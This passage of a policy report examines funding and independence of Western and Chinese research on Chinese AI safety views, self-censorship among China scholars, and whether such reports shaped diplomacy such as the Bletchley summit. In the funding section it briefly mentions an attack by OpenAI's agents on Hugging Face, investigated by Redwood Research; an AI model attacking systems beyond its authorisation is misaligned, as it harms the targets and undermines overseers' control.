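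Strict limits on exports of Chinese models would be more informative. Remler expects Beijing to spread its AI systems abroad because this extends the Party's reach, so limits would count against that part of his argument. They would also contradict China's objections to technology barriers. But Arcesati warned that such limits could come either from fear of dangerous AI or from a wish to keep Chinese know-how from foreigners, and only the first would support a cooperative reading.

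A serious AI accident in China would test the proposals most directly. In the Action Plan, China asks countries to share information about AI threats and prepare emergency responses. Schaefer thinks a major security incident could turn Beijing against open models. Based on how Beijing handled COVID-19, she also thinks it would not share what had happened.

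## Who pays for this research, and does the money shape it?

Analysts who see China's proposals as an opening for cooperation often work for organisations that raise money to promote cooperation. Organisations that study China as a rival also depend on donors, and one foundation has paid for both kinds of work.

That foundation is Open Philanthropy, an American funder that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It has directed about $7 billion since 2014, nearly all from the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Open Philanthropy lists two grants to the Safe AI Forum, which runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and one to GovAI, a research centre that began at Oxford. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records two more grants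 for the dialogues.

The table below lists these alongside funding for CSET, the Georgetown centre that translates Chinese documents and studies how China's military buys AI. The CSET figures come from the centre's annual report for 2025, CSET (2026), and three grant records: Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology* and the Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University*.

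| Recipient | Payer | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe AI Forum | Open Philanthropy | $1,167,513 in two grants | AI policy work |
| Safe AI Forum | Packard Foundation | $300,000 in 2025; $150,000 in 2026 | The International Dialogues, for 12 months each time |
| GovAI | Open Philanthropy | $2.5 million | General support |
| Concordia AI | Companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore | Undisclosed in its 2024 statement, as are the companies' names | Consulting |
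| CSET | Open Philanthropy | $55 million in 2019 | Launch, over five years |
| CSET | Open Philanthropy, as recorded by Good Ventures | $38.92 million in 2021 | General support, over three years |
| CSET | Hewlett Foundation | $275,000 in 2024 | Support for 12 months |
| CSET | Google.org and Craig Falls | At least $1 million each in 2025 | Research |

The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation paid for the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, and the Future of Life Institute supported the Oxford China Policy Lab in 2023. Brookings and Carnegie both run many programmes, so a general list of their donors would do little to show who pays for their work on Chinese AI.

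### Concordia's consulting fees

In the 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China*, Concordia said it was not funded by or affiliated with any government or political group. It added that its paid consulting for companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore was unrelated to the survey. Concordia called the fees a potential conflict of interest, but said it believed its findings came from objective analysis.

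Concordia volunteered this information, which many consultancies would not have done. But it didn't give names or amounts, say what share of its income came from the fees, or mention foundations or individual donors. Readers who trust the statement can therefore rule out government money, but they can't identify Concordia's main sources of income. China's Overseas NGO Law makes it hard for a Beijing organisation to take foreign grants, so local consulting may be the easiest income to find.

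The missing client names became more important once Concordia began publishing risk ratings in 2025. If any of the developers it rates is a client, Concordia is grading a company that pays it, much as credit rating agencies do. The promise in the 2024 statement covers only that year's survey. Concordia's unfavourable finding about Tencent's model would be good evidence of independence if Tencent were a client, but fairly weak evidence otherwise.

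The word "government" also needs a definition. Concordia wrote its 2025 risk framework with the government-backed Shanghai AI Lab. Nothing suggests that the lab paid for the help, but if it had, readers would disagree about whether the payment was state funding. Anyone who cites Concordia's independence should look for its current statement, since a small consultancy's clients can change a lot in two years.

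### How money can shape a report that no donor edits

A donor can affect what gets published without asking for any particular conclusion, most obviously by choosing the topic. When Open Philanthropy renewed its support for CSET in 2021, it gave general support but intended the money "particularly for its work on security and artificial intelligence", according to Good Ventures. The centre could still reach any view about AI, but it had less reason to spend the money on other subjects, such as quantum computing.

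Donors also influence what gets published by choosing whom to fund. Suppose ten equally good analysts study Chinese views of AI risk, and five of them think dialogue is worthwhile. A foundation that wants to reduce the risk of catastrophe through dialogue gives grants to four of those five and to one sceptic. All five grantees write what they believe. A reader who finds only the funded reports will think that experts favour dialogue by four to one, although the ten are evenly split. Conflict-of-interest statements would not reveal the problem.

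The hope of renewal probably influences grantees most when their grants are short and narrow. Packard gave the Safe AI Forum two 12-month grants, both specifically for the International Dialogues, and the second was half the size of the first. If the organisers concluded after a year that the meetings achieved nothing, they would be arguing against their own next grant. Packard may have halved the grant for reasons unrelated to the dialogues' performance, but the organisers would still have had to find the other $150,000 elsewhere. CSET had much more freedom in 2019, with five years of money and a broad subject.

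Researchers' careers may shape their work more than any single grant does. Oxford AIGI says Kwan Yee Ng manages Concordia's engagement with the United Nations, the global AI summits and Track 2 dialogues, and publishes research on AI safety in China. A finding that Chinese officials had no real interest in these risks would make most of that job harder to justify. Concordia also needs prominent people to accept its invitations. Wagner and Lindblad list the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Xue Lan and Zhou Bowen among the speakers featured from its forum at WAIC in July 2026. Concordia presumably wants Xue and Zhou to return, and it also reports on their work.

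The 2024 survey shows how a professional interest can affect the space given to an accurate finding. Zhou, Ng and Tse reported several Chinese experts' views on minimum spending for AI safety, and included the topic in their executive summary. Participants in the International Dialogues had asked companies and governments to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and governance. The investor Kai-Fu Lee and two other well-known figures preferred minimum shares of money or staff between 10% and 20%. If companies or governments agreed, organisations like Concordia and the Safe AI Forum would probably benefit. This does not make the proposal a bad one, and the experts did support it, but a writer without a stake in the field might have given it less space.

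### The same donor at Georgetown

CSET would have been an odd choice for Open Philanthropy to fund if it wanted to buy a reassuring picture of China. CSET's two large grants in the table total $93.9 million, about 80 times the total of the Safe AI Forum's two grants. According to an article on CSET's website, the 2021 grant was $42 million, not $38.9 million, and the centre's total funding was over $100 million, but the difference doesn't change the comparison much. CSET is far larger than the Safe AI Forum and works on many subjects besides China, so the ratio shows only that Open Philanthropy was willing to fund both.

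CSET's work includes some of the most detailed evidence for a competitive view of China. In 2025 its researchers examined nearly 3,000 AI-related contract awards by the Chinese military, and two of the researchers concluded that cooperation between civilian companies and the armed forces had gone from an aspiration to "a reality". The centre presented the research at a conference where the main speaker was John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China. Another of its events that year was called "How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition". But some of its staff study AI governance and international cooperation, so it would be wrong to call the whole centre hawkish.

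Open Philanthropy does not appear on CSET's list of donors for 2025, the year of the contract study. CSET's record makes it unlikely that the centre became more hawkish once the money stopped, as someone who distrusts the foundation could argue. It studied China's access to technology from the start, and it counts a paper on AI chips from around 2020, well within the first grant, among its most important work. A proper test would compare CSET's recommendations on China before and after the change of donors, classifying them by a rule fixed in advance.

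Open Philanthropy made both sets of grants, to CSET and to the Safe AI Forum, under the same heading, potential risks from advanced AI. A scholar who thinks China is a dangerous rival in AI could fit under that heading, and so could one who wants Chinese scientists to help prevent a catastrophe. A scholar who thinks AI is overrated and its risks remote would have a much harder time. The money is therefore more likely to make AI look important than to make China look trustworthy. Hawkish readers and those who favor engagement with China may both miss this bias because they share it.

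China dialogues are also a small part of this donor's giving. TNW reports that Coefficient Giving expects to give away $2 billion in 2026, about half of it to global health charities. One grant, of $36.6 million to Redwood Research, which helped investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, was 31 times the size of the Safe AI Forum's two grants combined. But losing either grant could be serious for the Safe AI Forum, and an organisation can feel pressure to please a donor even if the donor pays it little attention.

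The source of the money may soon change. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects wealth from AI companies to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if OpenAI and Anthropic list their shares. TNW raised the concern that outside scrutiny of those companies will then depend on their stock prices. The effect on reports about China is harder to predict. Evidence that China will never slow down would benefit a shareholder who wants American laboratories to move faster, while evidence that China might join a coordinated slowdown would benefit one who wants that slowdown. Berger said his organisation was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", but donors with shares in these companies will have an interest in what Americans believe about China.

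### Who pays for the warnings?

CSET publishes a list of its donors, so anyone can check who funds it. The 2025 list includes companies with an interest in its subject. Leidos, a defence contractor, gave between $15,000 and $99,999, and could profit if research on the Chinese military led the Pentagon to buy more AI. Nvidia, which gave between $1,000 and $14,999, has the opposite interest, because it wants to sell chips abroad and CSET's contract study informed congressional oversight of chip exports to China. Such small gifts could hardly have bought much influence, and Nvidia's did not stop CSET from publishing research that could reduce the company's sales.

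CNAS also promises openness. Its report *Red Lines* says the centre names all its donors on its website every year. The questions about Concordia apply here too, above all whether any donor sells something the US government might buy in response to the threat.

Some critics of ties with China name a sponsor in the headline. Human Rights Foundation's *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China’s State-Backed AI Labs* (2025) announced an investigation by Strategy Risks in partnership with the foundation. The investigation found that Western universities, including MIT, Stanford and Oxford, had worked extensively with two Chinese AI laboratories that it described as embedded in the surveillance system. Researchers had repeatedly acknowledged American and British government funding in the resulting papers. A human rights group is likely to sponsor work that looks for abuses,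 just as Packard is likely to sponsor dialogue among scientists, but anyone can check the acknowledgements in the papers.

### The Sanders panel

Accusations about money became much more prominent in 2026. On 29 April Senator Bernie Sanders hosted a 75-minute livestream from the US Capitol about AI as an existential threat. Two of his four guests, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, joined online from China, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). The others were David Krueger of the University of Montreal and Max Tegmark of MIT, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which funds the Oxford China Policy Lab.

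The criticism began before the event. Fox News' *Bernie Sanders' plans to schmooze with top Beijing AI experts ignites backlash* (2026) quoted Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, who respected Sanders's concerns but objected to discussing them with a foreign adversary. Representative Pat Harrigan pointed out that Beijing had just blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of the start-up Manus, and asked why China should help decide how America handles the same technology. Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the investor Marc Andreessen also criticised the invitation. Sanders replied that if President Trump could meet Xi Jinping, scientists from the two countries could meet too. Within a month, the two governments had launched their own AI dialogue.

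The critics were right that neither Chinese guest was independent of the state. Xue advises the State Council and Zeng runs a municipal institute, which is a good reason to listen carefully to what they say about export controls. But the objections Fox News reported were about government ties, and a government post is not evidence that anyone paid Sanders or arranged his event.

The two men's remarks were fairly mild. Zeng described 94 types of AI safety threat that his institute tests for, and traced them all to human behaviour in the training data. Xue called international governance "fragmented", and blamed uncertainty about the risks as well as tension between the two countries. Tegmark, an American resident with no Chinese government post, was more alarming than either, and put the risk of civilisational collapse from unregulated AI at well over 20%.

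### Payments and inferences in the Bitcoin Policy Institute report

Three weeks later, the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026) called the panel "the culmination of an influence campaign". It described three channels of influence: Chinese and Russian state media, a network of non-profits, and European billionaires. The institute (BPI) had its own stake in the argument, because it campaigns for American leadership in computing infrastructure and Sanders had introduced a bill in March to halt the building of new AI data centres.

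BPI's evidence on state media consists of publicly available articles and broadcasts. *China Daily*, for example, blamed AI for rising American electricity bills in a March 2026 article, while the Chinese government subsidises electricity for its own data centres. BPI showed that Zeng and Xue had often appeared in these outlets. In 2022 Zeng wrote in *China Daily* against "exclusive groups", a phrase from official diplomacy, and in 2025 Xue told the state broadcaster CGTN that American chip restrictions had pushed Chinese companies to innovate. These appearances show that both men are willing to support official positions in public, but not that state media had anything to do with the panel.

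BPI also wrongly placed Xue's CGTN interview of 20 February 2025 less than three months before the Sanders panel of April 2026. The gap was over 14 months, so the interview is much weaker evidence of a coordinated campaign than BPI suggested.

The second channel involves real payments. Neville Roy Singham, an American in Shanghai, has funded a group of left-wing US non-profits that oppose export controls and data centres. BPI relied here on a 2023 *New York Times* investigation, which used tax filings and found that the groups' output closely matched Chinese government positions. The claim that Beijing directs or funds the groups is an inference. Several congressional committees have demanded information, but by BPI's own account no group in the network had faced charges under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who lobby for foreign interests to register.

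The money in the third channel is European, not Chinese. The foundation of Hansjörg Wyss, a Swiss billionaire, gave $1,255,000 in 2024 to the educational arm of Americans for Financial Reform. That group signed a public letter in December 2025 demanding a halt to new data centres. The grant and the signature are both on record, but BPI did not show that the grant was for work on data centres. BPI tied Wyss or another European foundation to six of the more than 230 organisations that signed. It also treated the 107 days between the letter and Sanders's bill as a sign of coordination, although that is plenty of time for a senator's staff to borrow from a public letter.

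BPI gave the same figure, about $278 million, for Singham's payments to six non-profits and for Wyss's payments to a single advocacy fund. The match may be a coincidence, but a reader should check both numbers before repeating either.

Even if BPI described every payment accurately, most of this money went to campaigns about electricity, climate, war and trade. People can oppose a data centre in Virginia whether or not Chinese officials fear losing control of AI. The charge of foreign funding therefore has little bearing on Concordia's survey or Carnegie's studies, which need to be checked for the influence of their own clients and donors.

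### Which disclosures would help?

CSET's donor list is a reasonable minimum for disclosure. It names donors and gives broad ranges for their contributions, so readers can see who might have an interest in the findings without learning the exact amounts. A few further facts would help readers judge how independent the research is.

- **Clients whom the organisation also assesses.** Concordia could state whether any developer in its risk ratings has paid it, and when. Even a simple "no" for each company would answer the most serious question about the ratings.
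- **Money for the particular programme.** A think tank with hundreds of donors could name those who paid for its work on Chinese AI, and how long their support lasts.
- **Rights over the text.** Authors could say whether a funder proposed the topic, read a draft or could stop publication. Readers should treat descriptions of grants with some care too. CSET's staff reviewed Open Philanthropy's public account of its 2019 grant before it appeared.
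- **Roles in the events under discussion.** An author who praises a dialogue could say in the same paragraph that he or she helps to run it.
- **Travel and hospitality.** A report based on conferences in China could say who paid for the flights and hotels.

None of these would reveal whom a foundation chose not to fund, but it could publish the topics of rejected proposals without naming the applicants. If it had rejected ten good proposals to study why dialogue with China might fail, those rejections would explain the shortage of such studies better than a lack of willing authors would.

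## Do Western analysts soften their work to keep access to China?

Western analysts have a reason to soften what they write about China, because only the Chinese government can give them a visa, whereas if they lose a grant they can apply to another foundation. Surveys show that many China scholars change how they describe their research or what they choose to study, but the surveys don't show how often scholars change their conclusions. Analysts in Washington also face pressure to sound tougher on China.

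### The anaconda in the chandelier

Perry Link, an American scholar of Chinese language and literature, gave the classic description of the problem in a 2002 essay available on ChinaFile. He compared Chinese censorship to a giant snake coiled in a chandelier. The snake rarely moves and never explains what it forbids, so the people below guess what might disturb it and adjust their behaviour.

Link argued that the system works because the rules are vague. If the police arrest a scholar for collecting "internal" documents but don't say which one caused the arrest, the many other scholars who collect such documents can't just avoid that one and carry on. They all have a reason to hold back, and may also become more careful about whom they meet and where they travel. After China arrested two sociologists in 2001, one a US resident and the other a US citizen, a young professor cancelled a research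 trip even though she studied the Tang dynasty, which ended in 907. She didn't expect her topic to cause trouble, but she didn't know what would.

Foreigners without family in China hold back too. In 1999 an American news organisation invited a leading US scholar to discuss Falun Gong, a religious movement that had suddenly become prominent in China. He declined because he did not want to lose access to fieldwork, although no official had threatened him. An AI analyst could turn down a question about censorship for the same reason, and readers of that analyst's published work would not know.

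Link had less access to protect because China had banned him from the mainland in 1996, according to The Wire China's *Perry Link on Living with the Anaconda in the Chandelier* (2025). He still admitted he noticed the habit in himself, and he left his friends' names out of the essay to spare them trouble. But he relied on anecdotes and said the amount of self-censorship was hard to measure.

### What scholars reported in 2018

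In September 2018 a *Washington Post* editorial claimed that leading American experts on China often stayed silent about repression. The National Committee on United States–China Relations, which promotes exchange between the two countries, asked, "Where is the evidence?" (NCUSCR 2018). According to CSIS's *Self-Censorship Among China Hands* (2018), both sides of the dispute had until then relied on anecdotes and personal testimony.

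Greitens and Truex (2019), two political scientists and fellows in a National Committee programme, conducted the first large survey. For *Repressive Experiences among China Scholars*, they emailed 1,967 social scientists outside mainland China in May 2018, asking about the previous ten years, and received 562 complete responses (28.6%).

About 9% of respondents said that Chinese authorities had questioned them, often at supposedly friendly meetings over tea. About 5% reported trouble getting a visa, and 12 people believed that China had blacklisted or banned them. Among those who used archives, 26% had been refused access to some material. But 57% of respondents reported no such experiences.

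Officials seldom refused a visa outright. One scholar had been invited to a conference and assured that the authorities had approved the visit, but mentioned on the visa form a plan to travel on to another place. Consular staff phoned the hosts in both places and never issued the visa. AI analysts who travel to China for conferences could lose access in the same way, without learning whether their writing was a factor.

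Seventy percent of respondents agreed that self-censorship was a problem in their field, and 7% disagreed. (The paper's introduction gives the first figure as 68%.) This is an opinion about the field and does not mean that 70% censored themselves. Asked about their own conduct, about half said they had used different language to describe a project in China, and 15.5% said they had decided against a project because it was too sensitive. Twenty percent called political pressure from China very important to their research and publications, compared with 41% for the demands of tenure and promotion and 35% for funding.

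The respondents all objected to changing a finding to please Beijing, but they disagreed about whether it was acceptable for a scholar to avoid criticizing Beijing in public. A historian who publishes every finding in a journal but declines to write for newspapers arguably hasn't distorted anything. Think-tank analysts can't separate research from public commentary so easily, because commentary is a large part of their job.

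Caution can also protect other people. Greitens and Truex found that officials were more likely to warn a scholar's colleague that the research was sensitive than to warn the scholar directly. An analyst who cuts a detail after such a warning may be protecting an engineer in Beijing rather than their own visa. Readers lose the information either way, but such a cut is weak evidence that the analyst wants to flatter China.

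### Kovrig, Spavor and what came later

The survey closed in June 2018, and that December China detained two Canadians, Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor. Kovrig worked for the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, so policy analysts could easily imagine themselves in his place. Both men were still in detention when *American International Relations and Security Programs Focused on China* (Berris, Costigan and colleagues, 2021) came out in August 2021. It reports the National Committee's survey of 82 American think tanks, universities and non-profits, in which some respondents said they feared for their own safety in China.

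In 2021 China also imposed sanctions on MERICS, the Berlin institute where Rebecca Arcesati works. Sanctions on an institute can affect colleagues who had no part in the offending work, which gives editors and directors a reason to be cautious even if the author is willing to take the risk.

Truex wrote in his January 2024 essay *Researching China in Hard Times* that written sources were also becoming harder for foreign scholars to reach, even basic government statistics and Chinese academic journals. He cited a March 2023 Voice of America report that China would limit access to its largest academic database. He also wrote that a Western affiliation could make people refuse an interview, and that those who agreed were less forthcoming than a decade earlier. He was unsure whether his 2018 findings still held.

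Ito, Lim and colleagues (2026) report a newer survey from Japan in *Research Constraints and Scholarly Response*. They translated much of the earlier questionnaire, sent it to China specialists in March 2025, and received 362 valid responses, a rate of 63.1%.

| Experience or response | Greitens and Truex, 2018 | Ito and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Refused access to an archive or its materials | 21% | 7.5% |
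| Authorities contacted a Chinese colleague or acquaintance | 12% | 7.7% |
| Brief detention, or a physical threat | 2.5% | 3% |
| Described research in different words | 48.9% | 16.6% |
| Made research less sensitive | 23.7% | 13.8% |
| Dropped work because of its sensitivity | 15.5% | 10.5% |

The lower figures for Japan do not show that China has become easier to study. About a quarter of the Japanese sample worked on literature or philosophy, and 65% had not visited the mainland for research since January 2020, which gave them fewer chances to encounter the police there. Response rates also differed, and if scholars with bad experiences were more likely to respond in 2018, the earlier figures are too high.

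Staying at home does not completely remove the pressure. One respondent in Japan described a Chinese diplomat who listed places the scholar had visited and people the scholar had met, then complained about the scholar's public statements. Respondents were also influenced by cases of scholars detained or missing in China. Between 27% and 32% said these cases had affected each of three things: their topics, their methods and where they published. The effect on topics was the largest, although Ito and colleagues describe it as the smallest.

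### How much of this applies to AI analysts?

None of these surveys gives separate results for people who study AI policy. Only 37 of the 562 respondents in 2018 worked at think tanks or non-profits, and 8% of the Japanese sample worked at research institutes or think tanks. In 2020 the organisations that Berris and colleagues surveyed named AI among the subjects that needed more research. The surveys therefore suggest what AI analysts may face, but cannot show how many have softened a report.

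AI policy overlaps with subjects that China scholars consider risky. Ito and colleagues looked at the research keywords of 61 scholars who thought their own work was highly sensitive. They found that 36% of the scholars listed a keyword related to diplomacy and 30% listed one related to the military or security.

Severe AI risk is probably a safer subject than most, however, because Chinese officials publicise their concern about it and invite foreigners to discuss it. A Chinese think tank has published that a ministry ranks loss of control fairly low, so an analyst who repeats this takes less risk than one who describes how police use language models against dissidents. If AI analysts do soften their work, they are therefore more likely to leave out surveillance, censorship or military uses than to exaggerate China's fear of runaway AI. Those omissions can still make Beijing look like a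 more attractive partner.

### Hawkish pressure in Washington

Some American analysts worry more about seeming soft on China than about losing a visa. For *Under Pressure*, Cerny and Truex (2024) surveyed 495 people connected with American think tanks and similar organisations, out of 7,841 they contacted. About 22% said they or their colleagues had felt social pressure to express certain views on China policy. Of the 75 who described an example, 60 had felt pushed to be more hawkish or critical.

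One respondent refused when superiors suggested changes to a paper that would have made China seem more threatening than the respondent believed. More often, people noticed which views helped a career. An interviewee said funders wanted evidence of influence, which was hard to get for anyone who criticised both parties. Berris and colleagues had already found that some organisations feared being labelled pro-China. One of them said China's nationalist politics had made funders more interested in security research.

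Cerny and Truex also ran an experiment in which they promised half the respondents anonymity and asked the other half to enter their names, which only the researchers would see. If most experts were hiding moderate views, those who gave their names should have sounded more hawkish, but overall they did not. Respondents who reported social pressure did sound more hawkish when named, by roughly a quarter to half a point on a five-point scale. This result is shaky, because the question about pressure came at the end of the survey, and entering a name might have affected the answer. Some people also dropped out when asked for their names.

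The interviews suggest that people change their tone more often than their opinions. Several interviewees said they opened by acknowledging the Chinese threat so that officials would listen to the more moderate argument that followed. A reader who stops after the first page of such a report could mistake its author for a hawk. One interviewee guessed that colleagues exaggerated their hawkishness by about two points out of ten when they talked about China in general.

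The survey's 6.3% response rate is very low. Cerny and Truex acknowledged that people associated them with less confrontational views, which may have affected who agreed to an interview. Truex also helped design the 2018 survey that the Japanese one drew on, so much of the evidence for both kinds of pressure comes from work he shaped.

Security policy has also discouraged contact. Truex wrote that Washington policy circles increasingly treat ties to China, including language and family background, as a liability. The US Justice Department has ended its China Initiative, which investigated researchers with Chinese links, but Truex thought the program still had a chilling effect. He cited a survey of about a thousand Chinese American researchers in which 65% were concerned about working with institutions in China.

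These pressures may have weakened since Cerny and Truex's 2023 survey. Drezner (2026), an American political scientist, argued that China hawks had lost ground in Donald Trump's second term and that the president had become reluctant to criticise Beijing. Even in 2023, the experts differed widely on policy. *The Elusive Consensus* (Lin and Ralston, 2026) also describes American views on competition with China as divided.

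The pressures from Beijing and Washington do not cancel out. One analyst may leave out police surveillance to protect a research trip to China, while another may exaggerate Chinese military AI in the hope of getting a government job. Someone who reads both will still learn nothing about the surveillance and will get an exaggerated account of the military AI.

### How could anyone detect softening?

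A reader with only the finished report usually can't tell caution from honest judgement. Comparing several texts by the same author works better.

- **Private and published versions.** A funder or official who attended a private briefing can compare it with the published report. If the author privately called a safety institute powerless and publicly called it "promising", the difference needs an explanation. The author may have been protecting a source, but that rarely requires a more optimistic conclusion.
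- **English and Chinese editions.** Passages missing from the Chinese version show what someone considered too sensitive to publish in China. The author may not be responsible, though. In the 2018 survey, 18% of scholars had had a publication censored in China, and over a third of them had received no warning.
- **Work before and after a ban.** Greitens and Truex suggested that a banned scholar may feel free to criticise, while one who has had a single visa delayed may become more careful. A sharper tone after a ban could therefore reveal earlier restraint. It could also come from anger, or from new evidence about how Beijing behaves.
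- **Subjects that disappear.** An author who wrote regularly about military AI and stopped after a trip to China may have received a warning, or may simply have changed jobs.

Beijing banned MERICS in 2021 for displeasing it, so the institute's work can be compared before and after the ban. After the ban, Arcesati of MERICS drew attention to Xi's mention of loss of control, which is evidence in China's favour. A fair test would compare many MERICS papers from both periods.

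### Do analysts who use only documents reach different conclusions?

If access made analysts softer, those who work only from documents should be more critical of China. Colville worked from documents and is more critical, but Siddiqui and colleagues also worked from documents and still found subjects for dialogue. Singer and colleagues relied partly on interviews, yet were sceptical about CnAISDA's role within China. Graylin and Triolo attended the same Shanghai conference and disagreed about what they had seen.

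These few cases suggest that access is a poor predictor of an analyst's conclusions. They can't settle the question, because people who already favour dialogue are more likely to seek access and to get it. A better test would be to give the same Chinese documents to analysts who travel to China and analysts who don't, remove the names from their reports, and ask other specialists to rate the conclusions.

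Working from documents reduces some of the pressure. One respondent in 2018 said collecting and analysing texts online let scholars explore topics without asking anyone's permission. In Japan, specialists in literature and philosophy reported less interference and changed their work less than political scientists did. Historians also work with texts, but 22.5% of them had been refused access to archives or research materials, so relying on documents offers little protection when the state controls them.

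The database restrictions could create a similar problem for AI analysts. Chinese regulators have to publish the standards they want companies to follow, so foreigners can probably keep reading many of them. Officials have less need to let foreigners read academic journals, where Chinese scholars argue about which AI risks matter. If those journals become harder to access, analysts who never travel to China will know more about its AI rules than about the disagreements behind them.

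## Did these reports help bring China into AI safety diplomacy?

Whether these reports are accurate or softened matters most if governments act on them. Since Concordia published its first survey in October 2023, China has attended a summit on AI safety in Britain, and two American presidents have discussed AI with Xi Jinping. The order of these events alone does not prove that the survey helped bring about the meetings.

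A report influenced a decision if the decision-makers knew what was in it, learned this before they decided, and would have chosen differently without it. A citation or a briefing shows only that they knew about the report. A minister who reads a good argument for inviting a guest after she has already sent the invitation may quote it for years, even though it had no effect on her decision.

The best available evidence of a report's influence on a decision is the reasons officials gave at the time and whether their position changed after the report appeared. This evidence is indirect, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the report.

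### The invitation to Bletchley Park

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in early November 2023. The foreign secretary, James Cleverly, had confirmed on 19 September that China was invited, according to LBC's *China invited to Sunak’s AI summit despite Westminster spy row* (2023). The timing was awkward because police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for Beijing, which he denied. HuffPost UK reported that some Conservative backbenchers wanted the government to formally classify China as a threat.

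The best-known opponent of inviting China to the UK's AI summit was Liz Truss, a former prime minister. Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023) describes her letter asking her successor, Rishi Sunak, to reconsider and to work with allies. She argued that no reasonable person expected China to keep any promise it made at the summit. Air Street Press, an investor's blog, added that China regulated AI mainly for political control and had a long history of trying to subvert international institutions, and that the global governance project it would be joining was a "pipe dream".

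Some of the strongest arguments for inviting China came from a workshop that GovAI held before the summit. GovAI's *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?* reports that several attendees suggested the summit might be a fleeting chance to include China in global AI governance. They expected China to be absent from discussions at the G7 and the OECD, and thought it would be more likely to reject principles that Western states had begun to write without it. One attendee disagreed that Britain should invite China.

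Ministers gave simpler reasons. Cleverly said Britain could not protect its public from AI's risks if it excluded a leading AI nation. Sunak argued on 26 October that any serious strategy had to try to engage all the leading AI powers, according to *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together*. Jonathan Berry, the minister for AI, told reporters that the summit was about "the safety of our species", and that Britain would share innovations only with its allies (City AM, *UK minister*). These arguments depend on China's technical strength and the scale of the danger, not on Chinese officials' concern about AI, so ministers did not need Concordia's survey to make them.

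The survey also came too late to influence Britain's decision to invite China. Concordia published it in October, after Cleverly had announced the invitation, and its chief executive, Brian Tse, shared it with other attendees at the summit itself.

The survey could still have helped Sunak resist the calls to withdraw the invitation, which continued until days before the summit. But his argument in late October was essentially the one Cleverly had used in September, so there is no sign that the survey changed it. Tse may have had more influence through conversation before he published anything, since he is affiliated with GovAI and remembers British officials debating the question that summer. The best place to look for evidence of this would be the British government's internal papers from the summer of 2023.

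### What Britain allowed and what China signed

Britain invited China to only parts of the summit, according to CADE's *UK defends decision to invite China to upcoming AI safety summit*. The South China Morning Post reported that Chinese officials attended on both days, but that the organisers did not invite them to a meeting on AI's safety and security risks. This fits the approach to China that Cleverly described when he announced the invitation, which was to protect Britain's institutions, align with partners, and engage where that served the national interest.

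China's vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, spoke at the opening session of the Bletchley summit. He asked for AI technology to be publicly available on open-source terms, for developing countries to be better represented, and for AI to stay under human control. China then signed the Bletchley Declaration, which calls for "an inclusive global dialogue" and more research on frontier AI safety. Neither of the declaration's requests limits what a Chinese company may build, so Beijing gave up little by signing.

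Chinese observers quoted in Global Times' *UK inviting China to AI summit shows Beijing's indispensable significance* (2023) took the invitation as proof that the world could not govern AI without China, but they doubted that the summit would achieve much. Concordia was more hopeful in *The State of AI Safety in China*, writing that China's participation showed that dialogue with the West could "yield meaningful results". A year later, Carnegie Endowment analysts wrote in a commentary that the invitation had been politically challenging but correct. Because their approval came after the decision, it doesn't show why Sunak made it.

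### Concordia's briefings

Concordia named five of the organisations it had briefed on its first survey by May 2024:

- the Brookings Institution and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), two Washington think tanks
- Google DeepMind
- the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build advanced AI
- the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, founded by the former British prime minister

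Concordia also noted coverage in Politico and Sixth Tone, and a recommendation from Jeffrey Ding in ChinAI.

This is impressive reach for a small organisation that had just published its first survey. The list comes from Concordia itself, but a false claim about such well-known organisations would be easy to expose. None of the five is a government, so the briefings could have influenced policy only indirectly, for example if somebody at Brookings passed a finding to an official who then acted on it. A briefed organisation could help show whether the briefings had any effect by stating publicly what it did differently afterwards. Google DeepMind, for example, could say whether it changed a safety policy or contacted a Chinese laboratory.

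### Geneva and the nuclear agreement

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Concordia described the talks in its second survey as a new dialogue that "may involve AI safety", but the two governments had already arranged them by then.

The American participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had a better chance of affecting the Geneva talks, because in April they published suggested subjects for official talks. That left a month, which is little time to arrange a meeting between rival governments but enough to add something to the agenda. They may have influenced the agenda, but Ryan Hass, who takes part in the dialogue, later said the official talks went badly.

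The nuclear agreement is the most likely case of these reports influencing diplomacy. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Brookings–Tsinghua teams had agreed on the same principle about seven months earlier, and it probably reached officials, since both teams had close ties to their governments.

It is much less clear that the dialogue changed what the presidents did. Chinese leaders had been calling for human control of AI since 2023, and it is hard to imagine either president publicly arguing for a machine that could start a nuclear war. The dialogue may have helped a little by showing each government that the other would accept the wording, though nobody who negotiated the agreement appears to have said so publicly.

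### A gap in the talks

Good reports were not enough to bring the two governments together in 2025. That year, Concordia published its third survey, Carnegie studied China's new safety network, and the Oxford-linked researchers compared American and Chinese documents. Yet in late 2025, AI Safety in China noted that the official dialogue had last met in May 2024.

That autumn, on the sidelines of a summit in South Korea, Xi told President Trump that their countries had "good prospects for cooperation" in AI and other fields. The American side did not acknowledge discussing AI. A month earlier, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had told the UN Security Council that Washington would "totally reject" central control of AI by international bodies. American officials might not have wanted a meeting even if they had read every report in this field.

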